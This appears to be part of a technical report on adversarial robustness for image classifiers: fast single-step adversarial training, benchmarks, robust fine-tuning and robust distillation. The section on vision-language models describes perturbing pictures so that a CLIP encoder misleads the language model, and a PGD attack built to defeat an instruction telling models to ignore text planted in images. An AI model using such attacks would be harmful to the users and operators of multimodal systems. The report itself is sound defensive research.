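Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the budget. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They argue for this claim about users' behaviour but don't measure it. Their doubts about the budget are harder to dismiss. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture and changes the colour values underneath by half their range makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6. Even at σ = 1, which lowers clean accuracy to 47%, no certificate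 from 100,000 noisy copies can exceed 3.8.

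## Training experiments on cheaper adversarial training

The certificates from randomised smoothing cover only small ℓ2 changes. Adversarial training protects better against the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the obvious way to reduce its computation is to take one attack step instead of ten. In controlled experiments on small networks, the best single-step methods lose about half a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and train in well under half the time. But single-step training can fail completely, and the failure doesn't show in the training loss.

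### How single-step training collapses

A network trained on FGSM examples usually becomes more robust at first. Then, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After training, it had 85.21% accuracy on clean images, 85.99% under FGSM and 0.06% under ten-step PGD.

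Because FGSM always uses the full budget, the network trains only on examples at one distance from the original. It can reduce its training loss by making the loss rise close to the original picture and fall again further out. Teymourian and colleagues show this effect by testing a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. It kept 91.33% accuracy against steps of 5/255 but only 38.17% against smaller steps of 3/255. PGD, which can stop anywhere inside the budget, reduced accuracy to 0.19% at 3/255.

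Chao Pan recorded a collapse in more detail in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, as many training recipes do, and the averaged network stayed at 44–46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed more than two thirds of the robustness, so training barely pushes the weights back. A weak test can also fail to reveal the collapse, as the collapsed network had a robust accuracy of 86% under three-step PGD.

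Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct label, and doubled the maximum perturbation to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when they did this to high-confidence pictures, but tended to collapse when they did it to the lowest-confidence group, which was mostly pictures the network already got wrong.

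Several of the same researchers compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), they argue that the FGSM changes start to contain a pattern for each class, so the network can get the label from the attack instead of the picture. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean pictures helped at first, but the collapse soon returned. At least some of these experiments used a budget of 16/255, so the explanation may not fully apply at the usual 8/255.

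### Remedies

The simplest remedies make the training examples less predictable. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter start FGSM from a random point inside the budget, a method now known as FGSM-RS. N-FGSM draws the starting noise from a wider range and doesn't clip the result, so some training examples lie outside the budget. Neither method needs an extra pass through the network.

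A second approach starts each attack from an earlier one. FGSM-PGI stores the changes it found for each picture in previous epochs, so a series of single steps can build up a stronger attack. This saves time but uses more memory: on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured 18.57 GB of graphics memory for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for FGSM-RS. FGSM-UAP needs 4.58 GB because it stores a small number of shared changes instead of one per picture.

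GradAlign tries to keep the loss surface straight. It adds a penalty of

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is random noise within the budget. If the gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the budget, one large step is almost as good as several small ones. But training on this penalty means differentiating a gradient, which is slow. In Pan and Yao's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,575 seconds for the multi-step training it was meant to replace.

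Consistency penalties discourage the network from giving different outputs for a clean picture and its altered version. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derive such a penalty from the loss itself. Let f(x) be the network's raw output scores and L the standard cross-entropy loss as a function of those scores. Its curvature is limited, and so

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀ∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

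The first term on the right is the loss on the clean picture. The other two vanish if the attack doesn't move the scores, so reducing the right-hand side encourages both clean accuracy and stable outputs. The gradient is with respect to the scores and has a simple closed form, so it needs no extra backward pass. The inequality holds separately for each change δ. Training applies it only to the changes the attack finds, so it gives no guarantee against a better attack.

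Other methods use related penalties. NuAT measures the differences over a whole batch, and FGSM-RS-CS discourages sudden changes in the loss during training. LIET removes label information during training, which fits the idea that a collapsing network gets the label from the attack.

After each epoch, Pan's method measures PGD accuracy on held-out images and, if that accuracy has dropped too far, replaces the current weights with their running average. It also uses consistency penalties that need three forward passes per step. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and the method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack over four seeds. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

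### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. A backward pass computes gradients from the output layer towards the input, and carrying it one layer further gives the gradient for the input too. The method repeats this N times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by N, which keeps the total computation the same as for ordinary training.

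Free adversarial training is still much slower than ordinary training. According to *Fast is better than free*, Shafahi and colleagues needed more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier and two days for ImageNet, while ordinary training took minutes for CIFAR-10 and hours for ImageNet. Each attack step is also slightly out of date because the model's weights change immediately afterwards. In Pan and Yao's later comparison, free training was very stable but reached only 44.34% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Several single-step methods scored higher in about the same time.

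### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training often use different networks, training lengths and data, so their results are hard to compare. In the FastAT Benchmark of April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, with no extra data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy for a selection of methods.

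| Method | CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
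| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 s | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| "Free" training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 s | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
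| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |

LIET is the best all-round choice among the fast methods. On CIFAR-10, it takes 37% as long as PGD with weight averaging and scores half a point lower. It scores a quarter of a point lower on CIFAR-100 and slightly higher on Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT does marginally better than LIET on CIFAR-10 but much worse on the two harder datasets. Pan helped to develop both LIET and FGSM-UAP, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison, which the public code makes possible.

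Pan and Yao write that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result they are compared with. Many fast methods beat PGD trained without weight averaging, but the fast methods all use averaging themselves. Averaging adds 6.2 points to PGD for about 1% more training time. That gain is about twelve times what LIET loses by using a single attack step. Anyone training a robust network should probably use weight averaging before trying anything more complicated.

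Plain FGSM training does surprisingly well in Pan and Yao's experiments for a method that collapses. They keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, so they can use a version from before the collapse. By contrast, Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM-trained ResNet-18 had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

This safeguard doesn't always work. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.27, which implies that one run scored only about 3–5%. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46, so the same run must have scored at least 46% on that test. An organisation that trains with a fast method should run AutoAttack on the exact network it plans to use, since neither PGD-10 nor a good result from another seed is enough to show that the network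 is robust.

### New datasets and the cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues' results are less favourable to fast training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD training reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack and the best fast method reached 43.97%, a difference of 2.5 points instead of half a point. Their comparison doesn't include LIET or FGSM-PGI, which may explain part of the larger gap. NuAT, which did very well on CIFAR-10 in the FastAT Benchmark, averaged 18.60% with a standard deviation of 19.21. On a larger WideResNet-28, FGSM-RS ended at 0.00%.

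The differences are larger on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. N-FGSM and AAER, another recent method, score about 44% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.9% on PathMNIST. SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, reaches 35.54% on PathMNIST. SORA compares the input gradient before and after the attack step to estimate how sharply the loss surface curves, then shortens the next steps if it curves too sharply. Training already computes both gradients, so the comparison adds almost no computation.

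Different settings can improve some of the older methods, but those settings don't carry over between datasets. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign stayed below 9% on PathMNIST at every strength tested. Searching for good settings soon uses up the time these methods save. By Pan and Yao's timings, three LIET runs take longer than one PGD run.

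Teymourian and colleagues therefore argue that a fast method should work everywhere with the same settings, and say that SORA does. But they chose two of its three settings using PathMNIST, the dataset where SORA has its largest lead. SORA is also sensitive to its settings on that dataset, where raising one of them from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%. For an unfamiliar dataset, multi-step training may still take less compute once failed runs are counted.

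### Half a point and twenty-five

LIET's half-point loss on CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with the gap of roughly 25 points between these small networks and the record of about 75%. The report's earlier comparison of robust models gives a rough idea of what explains that gap. The image counts again include repeats.

| Step | Main changes | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (50.49%) to WideResNet-34-10 (55.27%) | larger network, twice the pictures | 4.8 points |
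| to WideResNet-28-10 (63.35%) | synthetic data, twice the pictures | 8.1 points |
| to WideResNet-28-10, trained longer (67.31%) | six times the pictures | 4.0 points |
| to WideResNet-70-16 (70.69%) | larger network, slightly fewer pictures | 3.4 points |
| to WideResNet-94-16 (73.71%) | larger network, five times the pictures | 3.0 points |
| to ViT-L/2 (74.97%) | transformer in place of a convolutional network | 1.3 points |

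The largest gain comes at the step that adds synthetic data. This division of the gains among steps is rough, because several teams trained these networks with different recipes and most steps change more than one thing. The gains would also differ if the steps were taken in a different order.

Network size seems to matter much less when no data is added. When Teymourian and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28 without adding data, ten-step PGD training improved by only 0.7 points, from 46.46% to 47.17%. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an earlier record network was too large for the amount of training it received. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the earlier one, which had 267 million. They also reached 71.7% with a network trained entirely on synthetic images.

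My reading of "scale" here would therefore put data first, with size and training length mattering mainly because they let a network use it.

Adding computation to adversarial training also brings diminishing returns. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

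Some of the gain from synthetic data may not be real. Pan and Yao warn that a very large set of generated images can resemble the test images, which would inflate the scores. They therefore excluded such data, so their benchmark doesn't show whether single-step training would still lose only half a point at the scale of the record models.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded robust model

A small organisation can benefit from large-scale training without paying for it by downloading a robust network and adapting it to its own task. Ordinary fine-tuning preserves only some of the robustness, so the adaptation also needs adversarial training. Of the uses for single-step adversarial training, this is the one where it works best. The downloaded network can also serve as the teacher in distillation.

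In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started from two transformers that others had trained robustly on ImageNet. They fine-tuned one of them, a Swin transformer, on an A100 for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. This took 2.26 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD and about 3.85 hours with FGSM. The next table compares four ways of fine-tuning at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD.

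| What training changes | PGD: clean / robust | FGSM: clean / robust | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 76.33% / 50.24% | 77.87% / 50.13% | 3.85 h |
| Final layer only | 85.76% / 53.43% | 86.74% / 52.21% | 2.32 h |
| Bias terms and final layer | 83.53% / 57.42% | 84.81% / 55.50% | 3.32 h |
| Small added layers (adapters) and final layer | 83.18% / 57.78% | 86.92% / 56.86% | 3.30 h |

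Training only the final layer with PGD saves little time. It still takes 11.98 hours, because most of the work is generating the attacks. Using fewer attack steps saves much more. Adapters trained with FGSM are more accurate than full fine-tuning with PGD on both clean and attacked pictures, and they take about a quarter of the time to train.

Across five datasets, training with FGSM took a quarter as long as training with PGD. With the Swin transformer, FGSM's robust accuracy was on average 0.39 points lower than PGD's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, while its clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively. With the other transformer, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.85 points lower.

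FGSM training didn't collapse in any of these runs. It did collapse when Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at 8/255, which suggests that the robust starting point keeps training stable. Full fine-tuning became unstable only at perturbation budgets of about 12/255 and above, and training only the final layer remained stable even at 32/255. Random starts and GradAlign didn't improve average robust accuracy, and GradAlign took 51% longer.

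These averages come from PGD-10, which did not detect the failed ELLE run. Zhao and Bagchi also report the best test result from each run, which somewhat inflates the scores. But when they ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test pictures from each of two datasets, the average gap between FGSM and PGD training was only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Absolute scores were lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, the PGD-trained networks averaged 26.4%, down from about 33%. The comparison between the two training methods therefore seems sound, but the robust accuracies in the table are probably several points too high.

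The best part of the network to train depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training all weights with FGSM gave 57.60% accuracy under PGD-10, and training only the final layer gave 32.46%. On Stanford Dogs, training only the final layer did better, with 33.37% compared with 23.82% for all weights. Adapters did fairly well on every dataset, so they are a sensible first choice.

Starting from a downloaded model mainly improves clean accuracy in this setting. The Swin transformer, trained with adapters and FGSM, reached 94.03% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.21% under PGD-10. LIET's ResNet-18 had almost the same robust accuracy, 56.69%, but only 80.68% clean accuracy. However, the transformer needs far more computation for each prediction, which may rule it out for a small device.

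### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also gain robustness from a downloaded component. LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, passes each picture through an image encoder called CLIP and then to a language model. An attacker can change the picture slightly so that the encoder's output misleads the language model.

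FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes only the encoder. For each training picture, an attack searches for the small change that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output on the clean picture, and training then reduces that distance. The method needs no labels. Because outputs on clean pictures stay close to the originals, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model.

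*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaVA models on four captioning and question-answering tests under attack. The ordinary model averages 1.0 and the version with a FARE encoder averages 20.1. Delta2-LLaVA averages 61.5, but its developers trained CLIP adversarially on web-scale data and then trained the whole model on attacked images. FARE is therefore much better than no defence, but it scores only about a third as high as Delta2-LLaVA, whose training was much more expensive.

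FARE should need only modest hardware, since the language model doesn't have to be in memory during training. The CLIP encoder has about 300 million parameters and divides a standard picture into 257 tokens, so a forward pass takes roughly 0.16 trillion operations. With a ten-step attack, one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around three hours on an H100 at the rate Bartoldson and colleagues assume. This is an estimate, and real runs would probably take longer and need several passes. An organisation that downloads a finished FARE encoder doesn't have to do this training.

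A robust encoder can also make other defences more useful. McDonald and colleagues applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the encoder of InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model that reasons in text before answering. Longer reasoning gave the original model little extra protection against attacked pictures, but it helped considerably once the encoder was robust. Written instructions were less reliable. They told the models to ignore text planted in a picture, and used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to work against that instruction. The instruction made Delta2-LLaVA harder to attack but made almost no difference to the FARE model.

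## Training experiments on distillation into small models

A downloaded robust network may be far too large for a phone or a camera. Distillation can produce a smaller one by training a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues proposed it in 2015 to compress models, and two very different defences have since used the name. Defensive distillation kept the network the same size and added almost no protection. Robust distillation produces small robust networks, often slightly better than the same networks trained directly, but the student still has to train on adversarial examples.

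### Defensive distillation and its defeat

A classifier's last layer computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a temperature T controls how sharply it separates them:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

If there are only two classes and their logits differ by 4, the softmax gives the higher one a probability of 98% at temperature T = 1 and 55% at T = 20.

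In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and used its softened probabilities as new labels for the training pictures. They then trained a second network of the same size on those labels, at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 for use. Their reasoning started from the gradient of the softmax output with respect to an input value xⱼ:

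∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For given logits, a higher temperature makes this gradient smaller, and the attacks of the time relied on gradients. Papernot and colleagues expected the network to stay less sensitive after T returned to 1. In the first experiments, training at T = 100 reduced the success rate of an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

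But training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once T is back at 1, a logit lead of 4 has become a lead of 400, and the rival's probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. Every term in the sum above then becomes zero, so an attack that uses the gradient has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is close by.

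Attacks broke defensive distillation in less than a year. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made three small changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the logits before the softmax, and got the model to output their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. The attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested, in all three norms. Distillation did force these attacks to change the images somewhat more. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ change rose from about 3/255 to 6/255, still within the usual budget of 8/255.

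FGSM still failed on distilled networks with rescaled logits, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. Papernot and McDaniel's result was therefore probably correct, but it showed only that one weak attack failed. Researchers now call this kind of failure obfuscated gradients.

### Robust distillation

Robust distillation starts with an adversarially trained teacher. The version that needs the least computation trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs on clean images only. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network as both teacher and student. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on clean images but gained almost no robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the teacher.

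The student therefore has to see attacked pictures. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which Goldblum and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the loss

(1 − α) · CE(S(x), y) + α τ² · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ))

Here S and T are the output probabilities of the student and teacher, CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label y, α sets the balance between the two terms, and τ is a softmax temperature, often 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far the distribution q is from p and is zero when they are equal. PGD finds the change δ by attacking the student. Training then pushes the student's output on the altered picture towards the teacher's output on the clean one.

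Melis and colleagues show that, for a fixed δ, the KL term is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the student's i-th logit is S(x + δ)ᵢ − T(x)ᵢ. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. With a teacher that gives "horse" 80% and "dog" 10%, the loss is lowest when the horse logit exceeds the dog logit by log 8, or about 2.1, so widening the gap beyond that doesn't reduce the loss further.

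Later methods change the attack, the target or the weight of each picture:

| Method | What the attack maximises | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | student's error on the correct label | student under attack copies teacher on the clean picture |
| RSLAD | distance from teacher's clean output | drops the correct labels altogether, and also copies the teacher on clean pictures |
| AdaAD | distance between student and teacher on the same altered picture | student copies teacher on that altered picture |
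| IGDM | depends on the method it extends | adds a term that passes on information about the teacher's gradients |
| SAAD | depends on the method it extends | gives more weight to pictures on which the teacher is unsure |

All of these methods still run the attack steps that account for most of the computation in adversarial training. If one forward pass of the student counts as one unit of computation, ten attack steps and an update take 23 units, plus the teacher's forward pass. If the teacher needs ten times as much computation as the student, ARD takes about 33 units. AdaAD also runs every attack step forwards and backwards through the teacher, which brings its total to more than 230.

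A distilled student needs less memory and computation for each prediction than its teacher. Training a teacher and then distilling it takes more computation than training the small network directly, but an organisation can avoid training the teacher by downloading one.

### Distilled students and directly trained ones

The fair test of distillation is to compare a distilled small network with the same network given ordinary adversarial training. The next table does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures come from *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026), *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025). The last column gives the score of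 the method each paper proposes.

| Experiment | Teacher | Best direct training | ARD | RSLAD | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.75% | 50.28% | 51.49% | 51.89% |
| Zou and colleagues | ResNet-56 | 46.63% | 45.78% | not tested | 47.75% |
| Lee and Chung | WideResNet-34-20 | 46.46% | 48.78% | 50.58% | 52.69% |
| Lee and Chung | WideResNet-94-16 | 46.46% | 41.66% | 44.42% | 50.34% |

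The proposed methods gain between one and six points, but ARD makes the student worse in two of the four rows. Part of the gain also comes from comparing against weak direct baselines. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging, but no teacher, reached 50.49%, which is higher than every direct baseline in the table. The best students in the table beat that figure by 1.4 to 2.2 points. This comparison is rough because the recipes differ. Weight averaging might also help the distilled students, though probably less, since soft labels already limit overfitting.

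Distillation seems to help more on harder tasks. With Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 22.32% to 27.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 13.33% to 23.42% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao's PGD networks scored 26.90% and 19.77% on these datasets, which cuts SAAD's lead to about 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from data, because the teachers in these two experiments, unlike the directly trained students, had trained on images from diffusion models.

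Unlike the gains from defensive distillation, these gains persist under attacks that don't use the student's gradients. Lee and Chung ran three such attacks on a SAAD student, and its accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, above its 50.35% under AutoAttack. If the student were merely hiding its gradients, these attacks should have done more damage than the gradient-based ones. The protection is still specific to the threat model. The same student averaged 27.19% accuracy against six kinds of attack that its training hadn't covered, including attacks with larger budgets.

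### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 network is a bad teacher, although it is the obvious choice. Lee and Chung distilled each of 15 teachers from the leaderboard into a ResNet-18 with six methods. They compared the results with the 46.46% that the student reached when trained directly with TRADES. The table shows eight of the teachers, with the first author of the work that produced each.

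| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student, average of six methods | Student, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen) | 46 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 53.45% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 267 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 52.28% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 267 | 65.87% | 48.18% | 50.82% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson) | 79 | 71.59% | 46.51% | 48.80% |
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag) | 11 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 49.69% |
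| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 366 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 44.75% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 36 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 44.26% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Dai) | 36 | 61.55% | 41.81% | 43.92% |

The best students came from the second-weakest of the 15 teachers. Five teachers produced students that were worse on average than direct training, and for three of them even the best method didn't reach 46.46%. The choice of teacher matters more than the choice of loss. RSLAD's scores vary by 11 points across teachers, while the six methods differ by only 3 points with the best teacher. Averaged over all 15 teachers, ARD reaches 45.2%, RSLAD 47.6%, AdaAD 49.1% and IGDM 49.6%. With the best teacher, AdaAD uses more computation than RSLAD but scores only a point higher, at 53.24% compared with 52.21%.

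In the table, Gowal's smaller network is a much worse teacher than the one with 267 million parameters, and a teacher with the student's own architecture gives worse results on average than no teacher. These results don't fit well with the usual explanation that a small student can't follow a teacher far above its own capacity.

Lee and Chung instead blame overconfident teachers. On pictures altered to fool the student, good teachers spread some probability over incorrect classes, while bad ones put nearly all of it on the correct class. Such an output is almost an ordinary label, so the student loses the benefit of soft labels and starts to memorise its training attacks. Between their best epoch and the last, RSLAD students lost 5.44 and 7.01 points of PGD accuracy with the two bad teachers studied most closely, compared with 0.20 and 0.15 points with two good teachers.

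An experiment with one good teacher supports this explanation. Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into the teacher's outputs, which made them more confident and changed nothing else. They then trained students on different halves of the data and compared the students' predictions under attack. The students disagreed more as the share of the correct label increased, and those that disagreed more also tended to overfit more.

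They trace the overconfidence to attacks that don't transfer. A strong teacher may hardly react to a change that fools the student, so its output contains no information about which classes are easy to confuse. By their definition, a change δ_S made against the student transfers if it moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under its own worst change, δ_T, as to its clean output:

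KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T))

This held for 98% of training pictures with the best teacher and 20% with Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network. Across the 15 teachers, those with a higher share generally had more robust students.

The evidence that poor transfer causes the failure is less convincing. With the 20% teacher, RSLAD reached 44.42% using all the pictures, 44.00% using only the transferable ones, and 43.05% using only the others. The transferable set did well for its size, with fewer than 5,000 pictures against more than 45,000 in the other set. Even so, removing the supposedly harmful pictures didn't improve the student. The share also depends partly on the training method, because it rose from 20% to 33% when Lee and Chung switched to SAAD.

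SAAD keeps every picture but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered version, which measures how unsure the teacher is, so a confident teacher has little influence. With Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network as teacher, this raised the student from IGDM's 44.94% to 50.34% and reduced the drop after the best epoch to 0.93 points. With a good teacher it made almost no difference, 52.69% against 52.55%. SAAD is useful for anyone who doesn't know how good a teacher is, but the simpler RSLAD with the best teacher still does nearly two points better than SAAD with Bartoldson and colleagues' network. A small organisation should probably try two or three teachers of moderate strength, and check how confident they are on pictures that fool a small network, before trying a more elaborate loss.

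### How small the student can be

Takahashi and colleagues distilled a teacher with 46 million parameters into students of four sizes. The figures below are for information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which trains the student to match some of the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs.

| Student parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% |
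| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% |
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% |

Robustness falls faster than clean accuracy as the network shrinks. Reducing it from 21 million parameters to 1 million lowers accuracy by 9.2 points under AutoAttack and 5.1 points on clean images, and each further reduction loses more than the one before. A developer who checks only clean accuracy would therefore underestimate the loss of robustness. Takahashi and colleagues didn't train the other sizes without a teacher, so their results don't show whether a teacher helps a tiny network more than a medium one.

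Robustness depends on more than the number of parameters. Lee and Chung also trained MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. It reached 46.50% with direct TRADES training, almost the same as the ResNet-18, and 49.88% with SAAD and the record-holding teacher. A compact design may therefore preserve more robustness than shrinking a standard network. Quantisation reduces memory differently, by storing each weight in fewer bits.

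Adding a second teacher that specialises in clean pictures doesn't make the smallest students more robust. Takahashi and colleagues' joint distillation trains the student to copy both teachers' outputs and internal features. A student with 11 million parameters gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of robust accuracy over IBD. A student with 1 million parameters gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Training took about one and a half times as long as with IBD, which took 260 minutes on an H100. Another method with two teachers, B-MTARD, reached 89.52% accuracy on clean pictures but only 45.12% under AutoAttack, which is lower than with direct training.

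A company with many kinds of device would normally need a separate training run for each size of student. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) instead train one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones, which share its weights. They first train the largest version adversarially, then use it as the teacher. Next they sample students of different widths, then of different widths and depths, and finally vary the number of channels inside each block as well. When they instead sampled students of all shapes from the start, even the most accurate one was 13 points below a normally trained ResNet-50 on clean pictures.

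An evolutionary search chooses the student for a device by finding the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness within a limit on operations. Testing every candidate under attack would take too long, so a small network trained on 2,000 measured examples predicts each candidate's accuracy and robustness. Its predictions are typically off by less than one percentage point.

The resulting students are about as robust as individually trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the selected MobileNet had 50.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.5% for a separate RSLAD run and 48.6% for direct training. The selected ResNet had 54.2%, compared with 52.6% for both alternatives. Both selected networks had slightly more parameters than the networks they were compared with. Mousavi and colleagues also didn't test with AutoAttack, which in Lee and Chung's tests usually gave accuracies two to four points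 lower than 20-step PGD.

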